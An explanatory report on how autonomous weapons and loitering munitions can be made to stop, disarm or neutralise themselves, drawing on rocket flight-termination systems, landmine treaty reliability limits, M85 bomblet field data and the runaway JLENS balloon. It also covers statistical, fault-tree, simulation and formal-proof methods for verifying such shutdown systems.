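| Self-neutralise | Low | Explosive remains, often with no outward sign that the weapon is dead | Lost |
| Self-deactivate | Lasts until the component runs out | Full danger before expiry, then as for self-neutralise | Lost |
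| Self-destruct | Blast and fragments | Low if it works, high if it fails | Best, though fragments remain |

An army that worries about secrecy will prefer self-destruction. Iran could put the RQ-170 on display because the drone came down largely undamaged. But self-destruction is an explosion, and people nearby rarely know when to expect it. FCNL, an American Quaker lobby group, quotes a survivor in Ukraine whose farm was hit by Russian scatterable mines. The mines went off about 50 minutes apart through the day, the last at around three the next night, and only rain had kept the children out of the yard. Erasing the software and encryption keys protects some secrets without a blast, although an enemy can still study the airframe and sensors.

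Neutralisation is gentler than self-destruction but leaves explosive behind. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and campaigns against cluster munitions, describes a test in which unexploded bomblets that had never armed were put in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling. About 24 per cent exploded. Those bomblets had failed by accident, and a purpose-built neutralising mechanism should do better, but someone who finds a weapon cannot tell by looking whether it was neutralised or simply failed. Amended Protocol II also bans self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, if the device can still work after the mine has stopped working. The same rule would make sense for drones, because a tamper charge that protects secrets in a deactivated drone could kill the technician sent to remove it.

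It seems best for an attack drone to hold fire, then disarm while it still has power and control, then fly to water or empty ground and neutralise itself there. Self-destruction is then a last resort, used only where the blast can hurt nobody.

Navies needed weapons that make themselves harmless long before drones existed. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless once they have missed. It does not specify how, so a torpedo that sinks harmlessly at the end of its run can comply. A torpedo can also turn back and hit the vessel that fired it. On 25 October 1944 the last torpedo fired by the American submarine Tang circled back and sank her, killing 78 of the 87 men on board. Many later torpedoes carry a device that stops them if they turn too far from their launch course. The device must measure direction independently of the torpedo's steering gyroscope,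 because a fault in that gyroscope may have made the torpedo circle.

### Rockets that end their own flight

Space rockets have the most thoroughly engineered on-board shutdown systems. In an autonomous flight termination system, a separate computer on the rocket gives the termination command that a safety officer would otherwise send by radio.

1. Before launch, engineers load the planned path, the permitted deviations and the areas the rocket must not endanger.
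2. In flight, several GPS receivers and inertial units report position, speed and attitude.
3. Redundant processors check that the data are valid and compare them with the stored rules.
4. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system ends the flight without waiting for a message from the ground.

*Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Ferrell, Santuro and colleagues, 2004) describes an early NASA version with four kinds of rule. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent of each for a loitering munition.

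| Rule | What the computer checks | Equivalent for a loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter threshold | Whether a measured value has passed a limit, as in erratic flight or low thrust | A turn or dive that no healthy drone would make |
| Map boundary | Whether the rocket is inside a closed line on the map | The geofence |
| Gate | Whether the rocket has advanced beyond a given line | The last point from which the drone can turn back before a town |
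| Green time | Whether the rocket could have broken a limit since the last valid navigation data | Loss of every source of position |

The green-time rule is based on the worst case. Suppose a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour loses every position source 500 metres inside its boundary. It could reach the boundary in ten seconds, so with 100 metres reserved for cancelling an attack, it has to stop within eight. With a working inertial unit like the F-16's, the same drone would have five minutes.

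A false alarm destroys a rocket that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so engineers guard against needless termination as well as missed failures. Ferrell and colleagues planned for at least three processors, each connected to all the sensors, with interlocks against accidental firing. They also kept the option of a radio receiver through which a person could override the computer. An earlier prototype had failed several times in 28 laboratory scenarios because of faults in its decision logic and data handling. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (2019) sets a reliability goal of 0.999, the same as the ranges set for termination by radio, and generally requires that no single failure disable the system. The unit weighs less than three pounds, so a large drone could carry one.

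The rocket system is only a partial model for a weapon. In Ferrell and colleagues' design, GPS calibrates the inertial unit, so a false GPS signal whose error grows slowly could corrupt both. Staff at a launch range can watch for spoofers, but an army cannot expect to do so over enemy territory. The rules also cover only the flight, so they would not stop a drone that was in the right place and diving normally at an ambulance.

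### How automatic termination spread

NASA tested its autonomous termination system on a sounding rocket in 2006. SpaceNews reported that in 2013 the company ATK flew another on a Minotaur rocket, using tracking data independent of the rocket's own instruments. In August 2014 a faulty sensor reading sent a SpaceX test rocket off course and its termination system destroyed it, which showed the value of that independence. In 2017 a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to leave Cape Canaveral without an officer ready to trigger its destruction. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes autonomous units as compulsory for launches from US federal ranges from 2025, and mentions a commercial version that its maker also offers for drones and military use.

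One reason for the change is speed. A NASA official told the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while a computer takes milliseconds. While a person decides, a rocket moving at two kilometres a second covers six to ten kilometres, but a drone at 180 kilometres an hour covers only 150 to 250 metres. A drone therefore benefits less from the faster decision than from not needing a link.

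Relying on a link to the ground can mean losing the vehicle, as happened on the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket in May 2017. Four minutes after launch, the ground lost contact and a safety officer ended the flight. The company later traced the loss to a programming error in ground equipment. Rocket Lab then flew an autonomous system on four launches in shadow mode, in which the computer made decisions but could not act on them, before relying on one from December 2019. An army could test a weapon's monitor in the same way, counting how often it would have stopped the weapon needlessly before giving it control.

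A shutdown system that works without a communications link can still trigger false or doubtful stops. In March 2024 the Japanese rocket Kairos destroyed itself seconds into its first flight because its speed and thrust were lower than planned. Its system followed the stored limits, so any mistake was in the predictions engineers had used to set them.

### Starship, April 2023

SpaceX's Starship rocket began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico after its launch on 20 April 2023. The FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, wrote to the company that the automatic system had issued a destruct command and that the rocket had broken up after an "unexpected delay". SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected.

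O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds, while Fortune (2023), citing Elon Musk, reports nearly a minute. Musk said the charges took far too long to rupture the tanks and that denser air lower down had probably helped to break up the vehicle. An engineer who studied the video frame by frame saw gas venting just after three minutes, which may have been the charges taking effect. It is therefore unclear how much of the destruction the charges caused.

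By O'Callaghan's figure, the delay was roughly ten times the three to five seconds that automation saves. The computer made the decision and sent the command, but the final step, destroying the rocket, took most of a minute. The system would have passed a test that ended when the detonators fired. If the rocket had been heading for a town, it could have arrived nearly intact.

The mishap report listed 63 corrective actions for the vehicle, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX redesigned the system, which has since worked whenever a flight needed it, and in 2026 deliberately used it to destroy a booster after a controlled descent. Such full-scale tests are expensive because each one destroys a vehicle. If a crew can reset a neutralising mechanism, however, engineers can test it hundreds of times on the same weapon and measure whether the weapon is really unable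 to fire.

Successfully destroying a rocket also creates debris. ProPublica found that two Starship explosions in 2025 forced controllers to close airspace with little or no warning, and that one airliner with 283 people on board ran low on fuel. Some newer systems only cut the engines, but the FAA notes that stages stopped this way have survived the fall and exploded on impact. A drone's designers face a similar choice between cutting the engine, which lets the warhead reach the ground in one piece, and blowing up the drone in the air, which scatters fragments over a wider area.

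### The landmine standard and its arithmetic

A munition lying in a field can remain dangerous for decades. Amended Protocol II sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the treaty requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figures.

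Self-destruction works only if a timer runs and then sets off the charge. The backup is usually battery expiry, which needs no decision or working timer. Once the battery drains, a mine that depends on it can no longer fire. This design is fail-safe because most electrical faults that drain the battery early also make the mine harmless early.

A mine still works after 120 days only if both mechanisms fail:

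P(still works) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(backup fails, given that self-destruction failed)

With self-destruction failing in 10 per cent of mines, the limit of one in 1,000 requires

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Of 10,000 activated mines, 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves, and the battery must disable all but ten of those. Combining the two mechanisms is attractive because a 1 per cent failure rate for the backup is far easier to demonstrate than a 0.1 per cent rate for a single mechanism.

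But the 1 per cent must hold among the mines whose self-destruction has already failed. An engineer who finds that 1 per cent of batteries in ordinary mines last too long, and multiplies the two rates, assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the self-destruction failures have a cause that also defeats the backup, such as a bad production batch or severe cold, which can slow chemical processes in both a timer and a battery. Of the 1,000 mines that fail to self-destruct, 50 then stay live from the shared cause and about 9.5 of the other 950 stay live by chance. That makes about 60 live mines, six times the limit, although each mechanism meets its own target.

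The treaty also allows a field of 1,000 mines to contain 100 live ones on day 31, provided that no more than one works on day 120. Villagers who return after a month could therefore face much greater danger than those who return after four.

A loitering munition's fuel or battery lasts for minutes or hours. Its expiry protects people who find it only if the energy needed to fire the warhead runs out too. Separate power supplies make the munition more reliable in flight, but one of them may leave the warhead able to fire after the engine has stopped.

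### The M85 in Lebanon

The best field data on self-destruction come from the M85, an Israeli submunition (one of dozens of small bombs scattered by an artillery shell). It is designed to explode on impact, with a self-destruct mechanism as a backup. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the claims made for the weapon with what clearance teams found after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. The M85 was then widely regarded as the best of its kind.

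| Origin of the figure | Share left unexploded |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and many of the states that owned it | Under 1% |
| British planning assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian test on hard gravel, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Estimate from a clearance expert's account, Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% |
| Three surveyed sites, Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

King and colleagues concede that their sites came from reports of unexploded bomblets, so a shell whose bomblets had all exploded would never have entered the sample. This bias is too small to explain a failure rate of 10 per cent. Each shell held 49 bomblets. If each bomblet independently failed 1 per cent of the time, 61 per cent of shells would leave no unexploded bomblets, and the rest would leave an average of 1.26, or 2.6 per cent of their load. Looking only at contaminated sites could therefore make a true rate of 1 per cent look like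 2.6 per cent.

Other choices lowered the survey's figures. The team left out shells that had failed to open properly, which can leave many more bomblets behind. The conditions were also favourable, with fairly new ammunition, mostly hard ground and gun crews under little fire. At another site, the clearance organisation MAG estimated only 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief visit, and expected a full search to find more. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, was campaigning for a ban on such weapons, but one of the three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. The study describes its counting method in enough detail for a sceptic to check it.

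The Norwegian test hardly tested self-destruction. Of 9,408 bomblets, 9,278 exploded on impact with the hard gravel and another 95 never armed, so the backup self-destruct mechanism could operate in only 35. It worked in 26 of these, or 74 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 58 and 86 per cent. The overall share left unexploded was low, at 1.11 per cent, mostly because the ground was hard. Without the backup, it would have been 1.38 per cent.

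About half of the unexploded M85s in Lebanon from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact mechanism and the backup had failed. Many others failed to arm because they were damaged as they left the shell or collided in the air. Neither mechanism could work in an unarmed bomblet, so the two shared a common-cause failure. A battery that runs out would have been a more independent backup, though it would have left the explosive in the field.

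The M85 still failed much less often than the older American bomblets used in the same war. King and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference came from self-destruction and how much from age, storage and workmanship. In its *Notice of Re-Release*, Norwegian People's Aid rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat, and adds that even this rate would have left roughly 40,000 unexploded bomblets in Lebanon.

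### American self-destructing mines

The United States reports far better results for its mines. According to *Cranes Big Bang Furthers End of Land Mines* (1998), the Pentagon said they could be set to self-destruct or deactivate after four hours to 15 days. The State Department said in 2004 that self-destruction had never failed in tests of more than 67,000 mines under various conditions. If every test ran the mechanism to completion, this is much stronger evidence than that from 35 Norwegian bomblets, but it covers only the conditions tested.

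Field reports suggest that self-destruction sometimes fails in practice. Landmine Monitor's *United States*, from a group that tracks compliance with the mine ban, records that deminers in at least 28 countries have cleared American anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing types. An intact mine found months after its timer should have run out has failed to self-destruct, even if its battery is dead. These reports give no failure rate, because nobody has compared the number of such mines found with the number laid.

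The American figure and the M85 results are compatible because a mine that has landed and started its timer has already survived the most violent part of its delivery, whereas many M85s were damaged before their backup could act. The American figure and the treaty both count only activated mines, so a low failure rate does not show how many mines failed to activate and still lie on the ground with their explosive intact.

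### The balloon with no batteries

On 28 October 2015, a US Army surveillance balloon floating at about 5,200 feet over Maryland broke its tether. It then drifted for hours because nobody had installed the batteries in its shutdown device. The balloon belonged to JLENS, a radar system meant to detect cruise missiles approaching Washington.

*Missing batteries among issues that caused Army's runaway blimp in 2015* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that a pitot tube, the type of probe that iced over on Air France 447, failed, and that the ground crew did not detect or correct the problem. Fans that should have kept the balloon inflated did not start. As the pressure inside fell, the balloon turned side-on to the wind, and gusts of up to 69 miles an hour bent its tail fins. The strain on the tether then exceeded what it was designed to bear.

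An automatic device should have deflated the balloon and brought it down within two miles, but it failed because its backup batteries were missing. The balloon drifted into Pennsylvania, dragging 6,700 feet of cable for three hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Blimp Crashes* (2015). The cable damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people. The balloon was also harder to track without its transponder. The U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017) records that the transponder was off because the FAA had told the operators not to use it.

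The tether also carried the balloon's electricity, so the break that caused the emergency also cut the main power supply, leaving only the batteries to power the deflation device. A valve held shut by electricity would have opened when the tether broke. It would also have brought the balloon down in every power cut, and the Army would have had to accept those false stops. If a device needs power to act, somebody has to check before each flight that it has power.

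## How sensing and shutdown are verified

A check before launch would have shown that the JLENS balloon had no backup batteries, but not whether the deflation device, once powered, could bring the balloon down within two miles in a high wind. Hall distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which establishes that it operates as intended. A system can meet every requirement and still fail in use if the requirements are wrong. The Patriot software that mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003 may well have applied its criteria exactly as written, but the criteria were too broad.

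Verifying a geofence means checking that the drone stops when its estimated position crosses the boundary. Validating it means checking that the geofence keeps the drone's attacks out of the town on the other side, even when the position estimate is wrong.

### Why a stop path is easier to verify than a classifier

The monitor described earlier has four states (normal, degraded, hold fire and stop) and six triggers. If each trigger is either on or off, there are 64 combinations of triggers for each state, or 256 cases in all. Engineers can write down the correct response to each case, and a computer can test them all in under a second. A timer that makes the drone wait 30 seconds before resuming raises the number of cases to about 8,000, which are still easy to test.

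A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms, so testers can try only a minute sample. They also have no rule that gives the right answer for each picture. If programmers could define a tank exactly in terms of pixels, they would not need to train a classifier. Testers instead compare the classifier's answers with labels people have given a set of pictures, which measures accuracy on pictures like those.

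This comparison makes the stop path look slightly better than it is, because the 256 cases begin only after a sensor or circuit has set a trigger and end when the logic issues a command. A full test must run from the cause of the problem to a weapon that can no longer attack. A stop command can be carried out without stopping the vehicle, as when SpaceX's Starship flew on after its detonators had fired.

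### How much a clean test record proves

If a stop works with probability R each time, the chance that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, engineers need a run so long that a less reliable device would complete it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the 0.999 that American test ranges require, at 95 per cent confidence, n is 2,995.

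| Reliability to be shown | Tests without failure, 90% confidence | Tests without failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate a given reliability is roughly three divided by the failure rate. Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 takes 2,995 tests with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. To be likely to pass, a device must be much more reliable than the figure being demonstrated. A device with a true reliability of exactly 0.999 would pass all 2,995 tests only 5 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, a device can fail no more than about once in 28,000 uses.

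The American mines self-destructed in all of about 67,000 tests, so the same formula puts their failure rate at no more than about one in 22,000. But this limit holds only for the conditions tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that every test took place in mild weather, that 5 per cent of real uses are in severe cold, and that one device in ten fails in the cold. The real failure rate is then about one in 200, and no number of further tests in mild weather would reveal it. An army that wants to show a reliability of 0.999 separately for every combination of day or night, heat or cold, and jamming or no jamming must test eight combinations, which takes about 24,000 tests in all.

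Testing the two legs of a redundant shutdown system separately takes far fewer tests than testing the whole system, but the results can be combined this way only if the legs fail independently. If they do, and each fails 3 per cent of the time, both fail together 0.09 per cent of the time. Showing a 3 per cent limit for one leg takes only 99 clean tests, so about 200 tests could replace 2,995 tests of the whole system. If the legs share 10 per cent of their failures, however, the beta-factor model puts the chance of losing both at 0.37 per cent, about four times as high. Separate tests would not reveal this, so engineers have to look for the shared causes by analysis.

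### Hazard analysis

American weapons programmes follow the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard issued in 2012. Engineers list the hazards, rate each for severity and probability, choose measures to reduce the risk and check that they work. An authorised official then accepts the remaining risk, and the programme tracks the hazards for the rest of the weapon's life. The table gives the 2012 text's risk ratings for the two highest severity levels. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) has since updated that text.

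| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic, such as a death | Critical, such as a permanent partial disability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High |
| Probable | High | High |
| Occasional | High | Serious |
| Remote | Serious | Medium |
| Improbable, generally under one in a million | Medium | Medium |

An unintended engagement that kills someone is catastrophic, so its risk never falls below medium unless designers eliminate the hazard. Showing a probability under one in a million by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure.

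The Department of Defense also ranks remedies for hazards, from best to worst: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce it, adding a safety device, adding a warning, and relying on signs, procedures and training. On this scale, end-stops that keep a gun from turning towards its neighbours rank above a monitor that blocks its fire. A remote shutdown ranks lower still because it depends on a warning and a trained operator.

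Software needs different treatment because, in the department's view, nobody can derive its probability of failure from historical data. Engineers grade it by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control it has. The top grade covers software that controls hazardous equipment when nothing else could intervene. Software gets the next grade if an independent mechanism has time to intervene, and a lower one if redundant safeguards cover every identified hazard. Where someone could die, both upper grades require engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run in-depth safety tests, while the lower grade doesn't require them to analyse the code.

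A full set of independent safeguards reduces the verification work a programme must do on its target classifier, but a single monitor does not. This seems sensible, although reading a neural network's code reveals little because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. A programme can also leave the work undone if it records the risk as high and an official formally accepts it. A completed analysis shows that someone considered each listed hazard and took responsibility for it, but it cannot include hazards that nobody thought of.

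### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. When several failures must occur together, analysts multiply their probabilities, assuming the failures are independent. When any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

Suppose that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle only if its classifier mislabels the vehicle, its monitor fails to block the attack and the operator's stop command also fails. According to slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, analysts typically set the failure probability of software to 1 because they cannot estimate it. The classifier therefore gets a 1. If the monitor is a simple circuit that fails once in 1,000 uses, and the stop command fails once in 100, the result is

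1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one mission in 100,000. If the monitor is also software, it gets a 1 too, and the figure rises to one in 100. This convention strongly favours safeguards made of simple hardware.

Fault trees are most useful for finding parts that safeguards share. If the monitor and the stop receiver run on one battery that fails on one mission in 2,000, that battery adds 0.0005 to the total failure probability, 50 times as much as all the other combinations together. Designers can remove this branch by giving each safeguard its own battery, or by making the drone hold fire whenever the monitor stops sending a signal. The total is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it, so the structure of the tree is often more reliable.

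### Fault injection and simulation

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and record how the weapon responds. They usually begin with hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the weapon's real computer and software receive simulated sensor signals and control a simulated drone. The weapon stays on a bench, so a wrong decision can't hurt anyone.

Engineers cut or corrupt one sensor at a time, then several at once. Suppose a drone has seven sensors, and each can be healthy, dead, frozen at its last reading or slowly drifting. There are 21 ways for one sensor to fail, 189 ways for two to fail, and 16,384 combinations in all. If each mission takes ten minutes on one test bench, the single faults take three and a half hours and the pairs about 32 hours, but the full set would take 114 days. Combinatorial testing shortens this by choosing a few dozen runs that together include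 every pair of conditions at least once.

Testers should write down the expected response before each run, including how quickly it must come. If GPS drifts slowly, for example, the drone should leave its normal state before its true position error exceeds its geofence margin. Testers should also attack the safeguards by stopping the monitor's clock, cutting its power or feeding it old data.

Fault injection is the most direct way to find a backup that doesn't work in practice, like the cameras in the detectors that failed without lidar. If a sensor failure has no effect on a detector, that result also needs interpreting, because the detector may never have used that sensor.

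The method shows how a weapon responds to a fault but not how often the fault will occur. It also covers only the faults that testers think of. A team that tested the failure of one airspeed probe at a time would have missed the combination that brought down Air France 447. A simulator can oversimplify conditions, with fog that blurs every picture evenly or a jammer that switches on and off instantly. Engineers therefore have to validate the simulator by flying some of the same missions in the real world.

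### Live trials under jamming

Live trials include many things that simulators leave out, such as vibration, radio reflections from hills, tired crews and mistakes in loading a mission. Ordinary flights can miss a fault in the lost-link routine, as they did with the Fire Scout helicopter, so trials have to deliberately break the link and jam GPS.

Testers usually run few trials, especially of a munition that destroys itself. Twenty trials can reveal a gross weakness, but even if all twenty succeed, they show only that reliability is at least 0.86 at 95 per cent confidence, which cannot confirm a figure like 0.999. Jamming GPS over a wide area also disrupts airliners and telephones, which limits where and when an army can do it.

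The Department of Defense requires testing to show that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It's hard to see how a fixed series of trials could show this for long, since Russian jamming made Excalibur shells inaccurate within six weeks. A trial against a known jammer shows only how the weapon performs against that jammer. For a shutdown system, it is safer to test whether the weapon stops when its navigation fails, whatever the cause, which testers can do by denying it all position data.

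The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports gaps in its ability to use open-air ranges to test long-range, networked attacks. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) describes the office's annual report, which found that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for artificial intelligence and electronic warfare. The Pentagon has since cut the office's staff.

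CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon get more trials from the same ranges by adapting its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash does not kill a crew. That makes sense for unarmed flights over empty ground, but it should not extend to trials with live warheads near people, because they face the main danger.

### Proof tests

A shutdown device spends nearly all its life waiting, so it can be broken for years without anyone noticing. A proof test, which has nothing to do with mathematical proof, is a periodic check that a dormant device still works. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ per year and technicians test every T years, the average probability that the device is broken when someone needs it is about

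λT / 2

If 2 per cent of devices develop a hidden fault each year, the average probability that a device has an undetected fault when it is needed is 1 per cent with yearly tests and about 0.08 per cent with monthly tests.

This assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose it finds only 80 per cent of them, because it checks the electronics but never operates the final mechanism. Over ten years in storage, the faults it misses give an average failure probability of 2 per cent. Testing monthly instead of yearly lowers the total failure probability only from 2.8 to 2.1 per cent. Testing the final mechanism as well would help far more than testing more often.

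Technicians can test a resettable mechanism as often as they like, but testing a single-use mechanism uses it up, so they test a sample from each batch and infer the condition of the rest. Testing can also introduce errors, such as leaving a valve closed, as happened at Three Mile Island. A test should therefore end with a check that the device is ready for use again.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, unlike testing, which examines cases one by one. Engineers describe the monitor in a mathematical language, state a property it must have, and use a computer to check each step of the proof.

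The proof that a drone in the stop state never has permission to attack relies on four facts about the logic: the drone does not start a mission in stop, every transition into stop withdraws permission, no rule grants permission while the drone is in stop, and only a technician who has recovered the drone can take it out of stop. Given these facts, if the property holds before a step, it also holds afterwards, so it holds throughout a mission of any length. Testing all 256 cases shows that each single step is right. The proof also rules out a long and unlikely sequence of correct-looking steps that ends in a forbidden attack.

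Engineers have applied such proofs to real aircraft. In a programme that the American research agency DARPA began in 2012, they rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter around seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code matches its specification. The kernel isolates programs, and security testers who had full control of the camera software could not reach the flight software. An autonomous weapon needs the same separation between its classifier and its stop logic.

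Proofs about neural networks are possible where the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved properties of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could define an unsafe answer numerically. A target classifier takes thousands of pixels, and nobody has a numerical definition of what an ambulance looks like. Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular picture's pixels will not change its label, but this does not show that the label is correct.

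Every proof also depends on its assumptions. Engineers can prove that a drone will cancel its attack before crossing a boundary, provided that its position error stays below a stated limit. If a false GPS signal pushes the error past that limit, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the drone. A proof of the stop logic likewise assumes that the processor works and that the specification describes what commanders need. Such a proof is very strong verification that the logic meets its specification, but it contributes almost nothing to validating the specification itself.

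### What test offices cannot yet measure

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends formal verification, run-time assurance, adversarial testing and failure path testing, among other methods. It also lists unsolved problems. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and verification cannot begin without a requirement to check against. Components whose workings nobody can inspect perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user towards designers, developers and testers, because no operator is in continuous control.

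The Department of Defense also considers that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are incomplete and immature. This affects remote shutdown because engineers can time the radio link to the millisecond but have no established way to measure how long an operator will take to notice that a weapon has gone wrong.

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature, so its procedures would not cover a weapon that depended on either.

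For supervised learning, the Department of Defense requires testers to keep a set of data that developers never see. The set shares no examples with the training or tuning data, and it includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. It is kept secret partly because choosing a model by its score on a test set tends to make that score too high. Suppose that developers build 100 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and pick the one that scores best on a set of 500 pictures. By chance alone, the winner will score about 93 per cent on that set, but it will score only about 90 per cent on pictures that played no part in the choice.

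The department adds that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result applies only to the model tested. Engineers often compress a network to fit a small processor, and according to the manual, testers should consider what this changes. For a drone, the safest course is to test the compressed network on the drone's own computer.

CNAS notes that a system's scores on technical measures may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that tools for assessing such systems are still emerging. GAO, Congress's auditor, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases and making more use of digital twins, computer models updated to match a real system. The Pentagon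 accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one.

### Retesting after a software update

A test result applies only to the version of the software tested. According to a 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, future fleets of cheap autonomous weapons will be updatable "at the speed of software". If an army released a new version every week and had to demonstrate 0.999 reliability for each one, it would need about 156,000 failure-free tests a year.

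A small change to a learned classifier can affect many of its answers, because they all depend on the same parameters. Suppose an update raises the number of correct answers on 1,000 pictures from 950 to 960. It may have corrected 30 old mistakes and introduced 20 new ones, and the new ones could all be on pictures of ambulances. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions picture by picture as well as by their totals.

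The Department of Defense requires retesting whenever a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Programmes are to use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and to look for new operating states. The operational test office can order extra tests of each new or altered state. If an update changes the possible transitions between states, the whole weapon may have to repeat operational testing. An update that let the four-state drone return from "stop" to "hold fire" would be such a change.

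Senior officials may also have to approve the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before. The directive doesn't specify how much difference is substantial, and many small updates could together produce a substantially different weapon without any one of them requiring a new approval.

The department also requires proof that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fixing a dangerous fault quickly makes a fleet safer, but it leaves less time for retesting. Automated tests speed up retesting, and War on the Rocks reports that AI tools now generate test cases and trace requirements very quickly. Developers can also keep the monitor and stop logic separate from the software that changes every week. The proofs and test records for that logic then stay valid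 unless an update breaks one of their assumptions. An update that lets a drone fly faster would break one, because the drone would need more room to cancel an attack before reaching a boundary.

Reusing old software carries the same danger. The Pentagon's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) promotes reuse to save money and time. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up some 40 seconds after launch because its inertial units ran software written for the slower Ariane 4, where it had worked reliably for years. A number that had always stayed small on Ariane 4 grew too large for the software to store, which shut down both the backup unit and the main unit within a fraction of a second of each other.

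A weapon can need retesting even when its software hasn't changed, for example after an enemy changes its vehicles or uniforms. The Department of Defense requires monitoring for such changes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the department's directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

### Verification by outsiders

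A government that wants to know whether another state's weapons are under human control usually can't examine the code, repeat a trial or question the engineers, as an army testing its own weapons can. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to check for human control without revealing military secrets. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts, with a treaty in mind that would ban most fully autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones.

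Their method uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The procedure has five steps.

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A sealed recorder calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because its design is public.
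3. A similar recorder on the weapon logs the time of firing and receives the console's code over the weapon's communications link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to check the recorders and collect the codes. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored code. It also checks that the command came before the shot.

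A matching record would be good evidence that someone gave the command and that nobody altered the record later. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove which person acted. The record also could not show that the operator thought about the decision, since someone who approved every suggestion within a second would still leave matching records.

The main objection is that software can change in minutes. A weapon that finds and tracks targets but waits for an operator's approval may need only one changed setting to attack without that approval. Gubrud and Altmann raise this objection themselves, and consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no hidden autonomous mode. States would also reject the intrusive inspections needed to try.

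They answer that the recorders are meant to verify how a state used a weapon in a particular attack, so a hidden mode matters only once someone uses it. A state that attacked autonomously would have no valid record to produce. Effective autonomous weapons would also need extensive development and testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale. They add that states regularly respect some weapons bans that have no verification, such as the ban on blinding lasers.

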